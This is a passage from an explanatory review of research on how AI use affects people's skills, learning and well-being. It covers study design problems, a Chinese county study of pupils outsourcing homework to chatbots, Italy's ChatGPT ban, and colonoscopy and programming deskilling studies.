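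Only 37% of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues recruited through the website Prolific returned for the follow-up. Many of the others had left Prolific, but dropout was not random. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each standard deviation of heavier use at the start, and 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher well-being.

The researchers used a Heckman correction to reduce the resulting bias. They first estimated each person's chance of returning, partly from how many tasks the person had completed on Prolific, and then added a term based on that estimate to their models. This number is useful because it helps predict who returns but has no obvious connection with later well-being. The correction can fail if busy Prolific workers differ in how their well-being changes.

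Hu compared the 300 students who left the study with the 1,200 who stayed and found no significant differences in their first answers. This suggests that the two groups were similar at the start, but it cannot show whether students left because of something that happened afterwards.

Repeated questioning can change people's answers, an effect researchers call panel conditioning. Someone who reports every four months how often they chat with an AI may decide to cut back, and someone who takes the same test three times may improve through practice. In Hu's panel, average social anxiety fell by more than half a standard deviation between the first and second waves and then stayed about the same. The students may have settled into the semester, since the first survey came in its second or third week, or they may have answered differently once they knew the questions. Researchers can separate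 these explanations by adding new people in a later wave. If the new people give the same answers as those surveyed before, conditioning is unlikely to be the cause.

Outside events are harder to account for. An economic crisis or a hard winter may make everyone lonelier, and the within-person model removes this shared change by subtracting each wave's average. But it does not remove the effect of an event that affects heavy users more than others. For instance, exams might isolate students who live far from home, who might also chat the most.

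### "Using AI" means different things

The technology also changes during a panel that runs for years. In 2023, using AI mostly meant typing questions into a chatbot that started afresh each time. By 2026, someone who gives the same survey answer might be using a chatbot that remembers previous conversations and speaks aloud. If the estimated effect differs between the two years, the cause may be a change in the users or in the product.

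An AI product can change within a single wave of a study. Zhang and colleagues collected their first set of answers between September 2024 and September 2025, so two people may have been using quite different versions of Character.AI when they first answered. The researchers could not see the platform's updates. They also changed their question about companionship, first asking people to choose one main purpose and later asking them to rate several purposes separately, so the two sets of answers are not directly comparable. A panel should ask which product people use and for what, keep the wording of core questions the same, and add new questions alongside the old ones.

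People also remember their use badly, since four months is a long time to recall casual conversations. Random errors make real effects look smaller. When half of the variation in reported changes is error, a simple analysis finds only about half the true effect. Errors that depend on mood can instead create a false link between use and loneliness, because a lonely person may remember more evenings with the chatbot than a contented person who spent just as many. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people reported a drop in use that the available records did not confirm.

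### Linking surveys to donated records

Records of actual use avoid most of these errors. Fang and colleagues linked surveys to the more than 300,000 messages in their trial, so they did not have to rely on participants' estimates of their own use. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes a companion study by Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI that combined about 3 million ChatGPT conversations with a survey of users.

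Researchers outside the companies can ask for data donation, in which users download their chat histories and share them so that researchers can match them to survey answers. A history can go back further than the first survey, which shows whether someone is a new user or has used AI for years. It also covers the months between surveys. If a person's use triples in March and their loneliness rises in the May survey, the history shows the order of events far better than the person's memory would. The text also shows what people talked about, so researchers can distinguish an hour of help with a spreadsheet from an hour of confiding.

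Donation creates its own selection problem, because people with the most private conversations may be the least willing to share them. In the deactivation experiment, only about half the participants shared their usage records. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking for less, such as the time and length of each conversation without its text, or by having software on the participant's computer sort conversations into topics and send only the totals. They should also compare the survey answers of donors and non-donors. Even then, a history from one service leaves out any others the person uses and may be missing deleted conversations.

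Even complete records would not show why someone's use tripled in March. Researchers would have a much better comparison if the cause was a price cut or new feature that reached some users months before others than if it was a break-up.

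## What have natural experiments found?

A natural experiment uses a change that the researchers did not arrange, such as a ban, an outage or a gradual rollout. When a regulator or a company decides who can use an AI system and when, access does not depend on the users' own loneliness, ability or ambition. Few studies of AI have had such a clean change. The study of the Chinese county, which reports the largest slow harm so far, uses a looser version in which pupils chose when to start using AI.

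### Comparing changes instead of levels

Researchers usually analyse such changes with difference-in-differences, the change in an exposed group minus the change over the same period in an unexposed group. Here is an invented example with two groups of pupils:

| | December exam | June exam | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start using AI in January | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Do not use AI | 68 | 71 | +3 |

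effect = (66 − 70) − (71 − 68) = −7

Comparing the two groups' June marks alone would suggest a loss of 5 points, but the AI users began 2 points ahead. Comparing the users' June marks only with their own earlier marks would suggest a loss of 4, which doesn't account for whatever helped everyone else gain 3 points, such as an easier exam.

The calculation relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without AI, the users' marks would also have risen by 3 points. The two groups may have different marks, as long as those marks would have changed by the same amount without AI. If the users' parents had left home in January to work elsewhere, and this alone had lowered the users' marks by 2 points, AI would account for a loss of 5 points, not 7.

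Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers compare the two groups' marks in earlier months. If the marks moved together all autumn, it is more plausible that they would have continued to without AI. But this check cannot detect the effect of something else that happened in January.

In real data, people start using AI at different times, which researchers call staggered adoption. A standard regression then uses early starters as part of the comparison group for later ones, which biases the estimate if the early starters are still getting worse. Suppose AI lowers one group's marks by 3 points every month from January, and lowers another group's marks by 3 points in June, its first month of use. Both groups' marks fall by 3 points in June, so the comparison shows no effect, even though AI lowered the second group's marks by 3 points.

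A method that Callaway and Sant'Anna published in 2021 avoids this problem. It puts everyone who started in the same month, g, into one group and compares that group with people who never started:

effect in month t = (group's average change from month g − 1 to month t) − (never-users' average change over the same months)

The researchers then average these effects over all the starting months.

### What happened to the pupils' marks

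Strömberg and colleagues applied this method to 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, using 30 months of exam results between September 2022 and June 2025. At the end of that period, the local education bureau asked pupils when they had first used generative AI. Almost none reported using it in 2022, but about 80% did by June 2025. The bureau also supplied homework marks, closed-book exam marks, and records of when pupils opened and submitted each assignment online.

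By this method's estimate, pupils' homework marks were 18% higher six to ten months after they started using AI than they would otherwise have been, and their monthly exam marks were 20% lower. The time they spent on an assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. The drop in exam marks was small in the first month, grew for about six months and then levelled off.

The levelling off has a simpler explanation than the one in the weekly model, where decay comes to balance the push. Monthly exams test recent lessons, so after half a year nearly everything on the exam is material that the pupil has studied with AI. The levelling off therefore doesn't show that pupils were recovering.

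China's high-school and college entrance exams cover several years of lessons, and outside experts write and mark them. In 2025, AI users scored about 7% lower on average on both exams. Among those who had started using AI at least two years earlier, the estimated loss was 24% on the high-school exam and 18% on the college exam. A study that ended after six months would have missed most of this loss.

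However, each pupil contributed only one entrance exam, from 2025, so Strömberg and colleagues estimated the two-year figures by comparing pupils who had started at different times. On average, the strongest third of pupils had started two to three months earlier than the weakest third, and they also lost more on the entrance exams (18%, against 11%). Part of the apparent growth in the loss may therefore reflect who started early. This is unlikely to explain all of the growth, because the estimated loss was much smaller among recent starters.

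The researchers also couldn't check whether users' and non-users' entrance marks had followed similar trends before the users started using AI. They used each pupil's last monthly exam before starting AI as the baseline. As a further check for the oldest pupils, they compared scores on the June 2022 high-school entrance exam, and future AI users and never-users had scored almost exactly the same.

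### Heavy users and homework outsourcing

Pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5% on monthly exams, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. We would expect this pattern if AI caused the loss. But pupils reported their hours in June 2025, after their marks had changed, and some may have used AI more because they had fallen behind.

Homework time separates the pupils more sharply. Without AI, pupils generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Of those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less than 50 minutes, which Strömberg and colleagues treat as a sign of outsourcing. Half took less than 45 minutes, which they call full outsourcing. These pupils got about the same homework marks as a chatbot's answers to similar questions, but very low exam marks.

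Other AI users still took between 50 and 65 minutes. They got better homework marks than non-users who took equally long, so they probably did use AI for homework. Their exam marks were about the same. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, interprets this as a sign that they used AI to help with the work instead of having it do the work for them.

The essay *the 50 percent problem* (2026) objects that even these pupils gained nothing on exams. Its author asked Strömberg about AI users who appeared to do very well after long homework sessions, and learned that there were hardly any. Only four pupils with more than five months of AI use had spent over 65 minutes on homework. The essay overstates the problem, though, when it concludes that half of all pupils fully outsourced their homework. The paper reports that share only for established AI users.

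The comparison also doesn't prove that pupils can use AI safely if they keep working for as long as before, because, as Strömberg and colleagues note, these pupils may have had stricter parents, stronger motivation or a better idea of how to learn with AI. Their earlier exam marks were ordinary, so they were not just the best pupils. But if a school made everyone spend an hour on homework, some pupils might do nothing useful with the extra time.

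The lost homework time also seems too small to explain the drop in exam marks by itself. The loss was 2.2–2.8 hours a week, or 5–6% of pupils' study time, while exam marks fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that practising from memory teaches more per hour than most other study, that pupils who miss it get less out of the next lesson, and that those who outsource weekend homework probably outsource other tasks too. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't measure any of them directly.

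### Why the loss stayed hidden, and whether it is shrinking

As the opening section described, a fall of this size in one subject looked ordinary to a teacher. County averages hid it for a different reason:

loss in the county average = share of pupils using AI × average loss among users

By June 2025 about 80% of pupils used AI, but many had started so recently that the average loss among users was still only about 12%. Multiplying the two figures gives the 9.9% loss that Strömberg and colleagues calculated for the whole county. Early on, both figures were small, so the county's loss was small enough that an administrator could easily have blamed a hard exam or a weak year group.

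Pupils may not have noticed either. Strömberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had to work harder in class learned more but believed they had learned less. Similarly, a pupil who struggles less with homework may feel the work is going well.

The loss seems to have shrunk over time. Among pupils who had used AI for exactly five months, it was about 25% in early 2023 and 16% in June 2025. Differences between earlier and later starters could explain this, so Strömberg and colleagues also followed a single group that reported starting in October 2022. That group's loss shrank in much the same way, even though its pupils had been using AI for longer and longer. They suggest that pupils or teachers were adapting.

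That finding would be important because it would mean that continued use did not keep making things worse. But the dates are odd, because the pupils behind the 25% figure reported starting before, or just as, the first popular chatbot came out. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and pupils in mainland China could reach it only by getting round a block. Doubao, one of the tools they used most, did not appear until August 2023.

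Some pupils may have given the wrong month. But pupils who had really started later should have lost less by early 2023, not more. Either these pupils used some earlier tool, or something else lowered their marks. Very few pupils reported using AI in 2022, so they hardly affect the main 20% estimate, but the evidence that the loss is shrinking depends heavily on them.

### Testing the Chinese study

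No outside event determined when these pupils started using AI, so the result depends on the assumption that, without AI, users' and never-users' marks would have followed parallel trends. The exam records suggest that pupils did not turn to AI because their marks were already slipping. In the ten months before they started, future users' marks moved together with those of never-users, and the averages differed by only about 0.2%.

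Another event in the same month is harder to rule out. Demombynes of the World Bank gave the example of parents leaving to find work. Strömberg and colleagues reply that marks almost never fell this far without AI. Only five pupils who were not using AI saw their average drop by more than 20% over six months. Hardly anyone used AI in 2022 and 2023, so most pupils in a family crisis then would have been non-users, and if such crises caused falls this large, the falls should have appeared among them. Demombynes accepts that other shocks probably played only a very minor part.

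The reply is convincing if the marks are reliable, but it is a little surprising that they are so steady. Among so many teenagers, one would expect more than five to have had a serious illness or a crisis at home. Henkel points out that the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. Teachers wrote the monthly exams themselves and could have changed the difficulty as more pupils used AI. To check this, Strömberg and colleagues looked at exams that were identical across the county and found a loss of about 23%.

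The start dates come from pupils' memories, although teachers told them to look up when they had registered their accounts. Marks did not begin to fall before the reported start, as they would have if the dates were too late. Dates that were too early would make the loss seem to build up more slowly than it did, so some of the six-month build-up may come from pupils who opened an account but didn't use it for a while.

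Never-users might be a poor comparison group, since by June 2025 they were unusual. At the start, their marks and recorded backgrounds were close to those of future users, but some of the background records look doubtful. About half the families were recorded as living on less than 500 yuan (about $70) a month, in a county where economic output per person was close to $6,000 a year. If the recorded incomes are wrong, their similarity is weak evidence that the two groups were alike.

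Strömberg and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a wider comparison group that added pupils who would start later. In all twelve pairs of published estimates, the results and standard errors for the two comparison groups are identical to the second decimal place. Adding thousands of pupils would normally change at least a few digits, so the researchers may have used the same comparison group in both calculations by mistake, in which case the repeated analysis is not a useful test.

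AI could also have affected never-users through their classmates, for example if friends who finished early distracted them, and this would distort the comparison. The study found little sign of such an effect. Going from a class with no AI users to one full of them was associated with a 1.1% fall in never-users' marks, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a 3.3% fall to a 1.1% rise.

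The size of the effect is the hardest thing to accept. Demombynes calls 1.4 SD "extraordinarily large" for education research, and the entrance exam losses are 1.3 and 1.5 SD. A more natural baseline would make these numbers even larger. The published SD of about 15 points covers all the exam results, including those that AI had supposedly already lowered, and the fall itself widened the spread. In September 2022 the SD was only 10 or 11 points, which would make a fall of 20 points between 1.8 and 2 SD.

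Averaging over many subjects explains part of this, as discussed earlier, and other research has found a percentage loss of about this size. Strömberg and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Turkey in which pupils who had practised with a chatbot scored 17% lower in mathematics once they no longer had it.

The results by subject are more puzzling. Pupils lost most in social sciences (27%), followed by science and mathematics (22%), English (17%) and Chinese (9%). Yet they reported using AI mainly for mathematics and English. Only 30–40% of pupils said they used it for any other subject, which is at most half of the AI users. If only those pupils had lost marks in social sciences, they would have had to lose more than half their marks. Perhaps pupils under-reported their use, or falling behind in one subject hurts the others, or part of the loss has nothing to do with AI.

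The study is good evidence that pupils who handed their homework to AI learned less. The flat trends beforehand, the results on the common exams and the sharp split by homework time all support this conclusion. The exact size of the effect is much less certain, and the 20% figure should not become the standard estimate for other countries until another group of researchers finds a similar effect in different records.

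### A month without ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT was a cleaner natural experiment because users did not choose it and had little time to prepare. The country's data protection authority blocked the service on 1 April 2023 because of privacy concerns, and access returned in late April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked at what happened to programmers, using public records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They recorded whether each of more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain did any productive work there on each day, such as submitting code. They compared the change in Italy with the change in the other three countries.

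In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced Italian programmers' chance of doing any recorded work on a given day rose by 2.4 percentage points, or about 10%, and the quality of their work improved on several measures. The effect shrank over the following days. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, but over the longer period, up to 11 April, they closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks).

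Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down. In early 2023 it often produced faulty code, and a beginner could spend hours trying to fix it. Experienced programmers apparently used it mainly for debugging, where it helped.

Although the ban was sudden, the comparison still assumes that work in Italy and the other countries would have followed parallel trends without it. Easter fell on 9 April that year, and many people in Spain take time off in the week before it. If Spanish programmers worked less than usual, Italians would have seemed to work more by comparison. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested for seasonal effects using two activities for which people don't use ChatGPT, creating a wiki page and making a project public. They concluded that seasonal factors were unlikely to explain their results.

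The estimate is also an average that includes people who had never used ChatGPT and people who got around the ban. There was some evidence that Italians turned to virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. The effect on people who lost access was probably larger.

For slow harm, the timing matters more than any of this. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, so the ban could not show whether years of use erode programming skill, and the analysis covers only the first days without it. A similar ban today would affect people who have relied on AI for much longer, but a fall in their output could come from disrupted routines as well as from lost skill.

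### Earnings and hours in Denmark

Using register data, the Danish researchers Humlum and Vestergaard (March 2026) rule out effects of more than 2% on earnings and working hours two years after ChatGPT's launch.

This null result is evidence against the idea that AI quickly made its users much less valuable to employers, but it is only weak evidence about whether they lost skills. An accountant who could no longer do the job without a chatbot, but still did it well with one, would probably earn the same as before. Pay also changes slowly, since many people's wages depend on contracts and seniority. Earnings may therefore not reveal a loss of skill, just as the Chinese pupils' homework marks did not reveal that they would do worse in exams.

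### Why the launch of ChatGPT is a poor dividing line

The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is hard to use as a natural experiment because most countries got access on the same day, which left no similar group without it. Facebook, by contrast, reached American colleges one after another. A simple comparison of the world before and after ChatGPT's launch would mix its effects with those of everything else that changed, including schools' recovery from the pandemic.

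The date is also a poor guide to when any particular person was exposed. In the Chinese county, most AI users started in 2024 or 2025. An effect that builds up as people start using AI appears in a graph as a slow bend rather than a sudden step, which makes it easy to confuse with a trend already under way.

Researchers can do better by making a comparison with something that AI should have affected less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a study of the mathematics platform ALEKS by Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, compared word problems with graph problems before and after the launch date. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but the platform's graph problems were much harder to outsource because students had to read a diagram and move points around on the screen. A change in the students, the courses or the platform should have affected both kinds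 of problem. The declines in study time described in the opening section, such as 26.9% among college students, are for word problems relative to graph problems.

Before the launch, college students had been getting slower at word problems relative to graph problems, by about 0.7% a quarter. The change after the launch went in the opposite direction, so the study probably underestimates it.

A second comparison was between supervised and unsupervised tests. Over eleven quarters, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 11.6% on unsupervised placement tests but did not change on supervised tests. If students had just become quicker at word problems, they would have been quicker on both.

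To see whether students had also learned less, the researchers used the roughly one in thirty questions that the platform had assigned at random. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students used to get a question right, about 53% would now. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same question from 60% to about 74%. Chatbot use explains both changes, whereas it is hard to think of a change in teaching that would lower scores in one setting and raise them in the other.

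The estimated loss of knowledge, based on 6,698 answers, is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The data also do not show which students used AI. If reliance on chatbots made students worse at graph problems too, the comparison would miss that part of the harm.

The method will become less useful as AI improves. Models can now read diagrams and operate web pages, so students can have AI do graph problems too. Both kinds of problem may then show the same decline, so the difference between them could shrink even while students are learning less of both.

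## How can a study tell lost skill from a changed habit?

A programmer who has worked with an AI assistant for two years may do badly on a test without it for several reasons. She may have lost a skill because she stopped practising it, which is called deskilling. She may never have learned the skill, because the assistant did that part of the job from the start. She may still be able to solve the problems but make less effort because she is used to quick answers. Or suddenly losing a familiar tool may have disoriented her, in which case she would do better a few days later.

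These explanations call for different responses. A jolt passes by itself, but someone who makes too little effort needs a reason to try, someone who has lost a skill needs practice, and someone who never learned it needs teaching. The monthly exams in the Chinese county covered recent lessons, so the low marks mostly reflect material that pupils never learned.

### Take the AI away, then test twice

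To tell the explanations apart, researchers could first test people working without AI, let them use it for some months, and then take it away. They would test everyone again right after that and a few weeks later, then retrain them and record how long they take to reach the expected level. A randomly chosen comparison group would do the same work without AI and take the same tests. The table shows how the AI group should compare with that group.

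| | Before using AI | Just after removal | Weeks later | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Equally good | Worse | Still worse | Quicker than for a beginner |
| Skill never learned | Equally poor | Worse | Still worse | As slow as for a beginner |
| Less effort | Equal | Worse | Depends on whether the habit lasts | Hardly needed |
| Jolt of losing the tool | Equal | Worse | Equal again | Not needed |

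To detect low effort, researchers could also pay a random half of the participants for correct answers. If the gap disappears among the paid participants, they still had the skill. The delayed test is harder to interpret if people practise before it, because they may improve either by getting over the initial disruption of losing AI or by regaining a lost skill. Few hospitals would let their doctors stop work for a month to prevent such practice, so researchers would at least have to record how much work people did without AI.

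### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

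This is a before-and-after comparison with no control centre working without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex hardly altered the estimate, but the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

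The results with AI also suggest that the patients had changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies done with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Based on randomised trials, people had expected AI to raise the rate by about 8 points. If deskilling caused the whole fall, it must have outweighed the benefit of using AI. A shift towards patients with fewer adenomas would lower the rate both with and without AI.

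Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate at the centre that started highest, at 39.7%, fell by 12 percentage points, while the rates at the two centres that started below 23% fell by less than 4. Regression to the mean could explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others. It would explain the average fall only if the initial rate across all four centres was unusually high that autumn by chance.

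Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably didn't lose skill in the strict sense. They had 27.6 years of experience on average and still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they had hardly stopped practising. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without the tool. In an experiment they cite, people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI to mark a growth might also search less thoroughly without it, which would be a changed habit.

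Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. The study of the same name, by Budzyń and colleagues, had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the lining, which might have helped to test this idea. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

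### What happened when Norwegian doctors lost the AI

A later Norwegian trial came closer to the ideal design because it took the AI away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

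| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after removal than before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, though not with one quite as steep as in Poland. The AI had not helped them, so they may have paid it little attention and had no chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came well over a year after their first, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that last phase.

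Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish study tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas their Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped. A deskilling effect might exist during use and disappear afterwards, which would fit a changed habit better than a lost skill. But the Norwegian study pooled all the colonoscopies done after the AI was removed, so its results don't show whether doctors did worse at first and then recovered. The two studies also counted different things, and the Norwegian figures would not show a decline in spotting growths under 5 millimetres.

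In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high detection rates continued to improve in colonoscopies without AI, and those with low rates showed no significant change. A letter about this study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found larger adenomas and cancers more often when they worked without AI, perhaps because the tool drew their attention to trivial growths. The study did not randomise patients, so this needs testing too. If it is true, the harm happens while the AI is on, so a test of unaided skill would miss it.

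### Can ten minutes of AI use show anything about years?

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants, which the colonoscopy studies did not do, but each session took only about 15 minutes. In three experiments with 1,222 people in total, one group could ask a chatbot for help with a series of problems and the other worked alone. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups the same three final problems, which anyone could skip without penalty.

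| | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass this check by copying the chatbot's answers. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken without AI. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

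People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so the AI group had not lost a skill. Part of the gap between them and the control group may come from missed practice, because the control group had just worked through the earlier problems alone and seen the correct answer after each mistake. Lower effort also played a part. In the reading experiment, the AI group solved about 83% of the problems they didn't skip and the control group about 90%, so skipping could account for roughly half of the 13-point overall gap. People can also put less effort into the problems they do answer, especially when, as here, their pay doesn't depend on getting answers right.

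The disruption of losing the tool is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the second and third experiments, the control group also had a sidebar that disappeared before the final problems, so the change on the screen can't explain the gap. But the control group's sidebar contained only old solutions or general tips, and losing a chatbot that supplies every answer is probably more disruptive.

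How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well at the start, but people chose how to use the chatbot, and someone who wanted to finish quickly might both ask for answers and skip hard problems.

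This kind of experiment measures the effect of only one exposure in the weekly model of repeated exposure. Liu and colleagues tested people straight after removing the AI, so the effect may have worn off within the hour. They suggest that it could instead reinforce itself, because each quick answer makes unaided work seem slower and the next request more tempting. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Even a short-lived effect could matter for someone who consults a chatbot many times a day, because it may seldom have time to wear off between uses. To find out whether the effect fades or builds up, researchers would have to repeat the sessions for months and test people both on the same day and after a week without AI.

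### Learning something new with AI

The main risk for beginners is that they never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that, of the 52 engineers who took part, those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The group with the assistant did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code and, on average, did not save a significant amount of time.

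Shen and Tamkin distinguished six ways of working with the assistant. In three, participants thought about the code themselves, for example by asking for explanations, and learned more. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) points out that even these participants scored below the group without AI. Participants again chose how to use the tool, and they took the quiz right after the task. Some evidence suggests such differences can last. Caosun and Aral cite a study by Barcaui in which students who had learned with ChatGPT remembered significantly less after 45 days than those who had learned without it.

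The undergraduate trial by Contractor and Reyes, from the opening section, had the opposite result. The 211 students had up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write their essays. On a test immediately afterwards, those allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. Nearly everyone returned a week later for a new test, and the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. The effect was 0.27 standard deviations both times. Students with AI access broke the test rules more often, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could explain up to a third of the immediate gain.

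Testing students again a week later also separated what they had learned from what the AI had written for them. About a third of the AI users had the chatbot do the work, for instance by drafting the essay. Their first essays were 0.54 SD better than those of students without AI, but a week later, when they wrote without AI, the difference was 0.02 SD. About half had the chatbot explain things. Their first essays were hardly better, but their gain on the knowledge test largely lasted (0.29 SD after a week, just short of statistical significance).

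These students had a fixed time slot and little else to do, so those who saved time on writing spent it on reading. Outside a laboratory, they might have finished early. Contractor and Reyes therefore do not conclude that widespread AI use will raise learning overall. They also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 SD. Learners often did worse where the AI could do the practice for them, and better where researchers had set it up as a coach. In the Turkish trial mentioned earlier, a second version of the chatbot gave hints instead of answers, and pupils who practised with it did not do worse on the exam.

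An average effect near zero can also hide gains for some people and losses for others. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment in which Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers AI to help with drafting. On a later task without it, senior lawyers did better than the control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly. Some may have learned from the AI, while others may have used it in place of practice.

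Sometimes a software failure at a workplace takes the AI tool away, and researchers can measure how people perform without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied call-centre workers whose AI assistant suggested replies to customers. Yao reports that during outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before getting it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, although they had also gained experience in the meantime.

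### Evidence from longer use

Deskilling in the strict sense should take months or years, and there is little evidence covering such periods. In the year-long study of cancer specialists mentioned earlier, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) call the specialists' decline in judgement "intuition rust". According to Caosun and Aral, it followed early gains in productivity. A year is a much more suitable period than 15 minutes. But specialists whose judgement seems duller while they are using AI may have lost an ability or just got into the habit of deferring to the tool. Testing them repeatedly on cases without AI, with a comparison group, could show which.

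Older software provides a clearer example of forgetting. In a 2018 study described by Scientific American, Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team examined accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their employer withdrew the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. A study lasting a few months might have found no loss of skill.

Yao's study, the largest long-term study of AI and skill, follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where users practise and are rated by their contest results. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users whose records showed these signs more strongly improved more slowly. Users one standard deviation higher on this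 measure gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain.

The link was not significant among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. In one of these, the university contest ICPC, recent entrants whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern were on teams that scored somewhat higher (p = 0.055). Yao interprets this to mean that some programmers use AI to practise better while others use it to avoid practice, and that the qualifying rounds keep out most of the second group.

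This is reasonable, but the data have other possible explanations. A programmer who chooses easier problems will also solve more of them at the first attempt. The shift in practice did not closely match the release of ChatGPT or of GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant. Codeforces contests are unsupervised, so some competitors may use AI during them. Because ratings are relative, this could lower the ratings of people who don't. Only the supervised contests measure what people can do alone, and their entrants are a small and highly selected group. A supervised test of a random sample of Codeforces users, repeated every year, would give much better evidence.

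### When is a lost skill a harm?

Some lost skills may not matter. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people naturally practise that part less and turn to other things, as they did with calculators and autopilot. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable, working poorly or misleading.

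Yao likewise thinks losing a routine skill looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but points out that people need expertise to catch its mistakes. On a business problem that was too hard for GPT-4, consultants who used it were 19% less likely to find a correct solution than those who did not. Shen and Tamkin's results make this more worrying, because developers who used AI had learned least about diagnosing errors, the skill they would need to check the AI's code.

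But the need to check AI does not justify preserving every skill. A human check helps only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce by overruling good answers, and this gets harder as AI improves, even for people who have kept their skills. How important it is to be able to work during an outage depends on how long outages last and how much damage a delay would do. Accountants can often wait a day, unlike a surgeon halfway through an operation. Liu and colleagues add that some skills are worth preserving because people need them to learn others. For example, a pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if they never need fractions at work.

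Whether a loss is worthwhile can also depend on who decides how much AI to use. Caosun and Aral show this with a model of a worker who gradually loses skill by using AI. In a simple version, with the values from one of their illustrations, it becomes:

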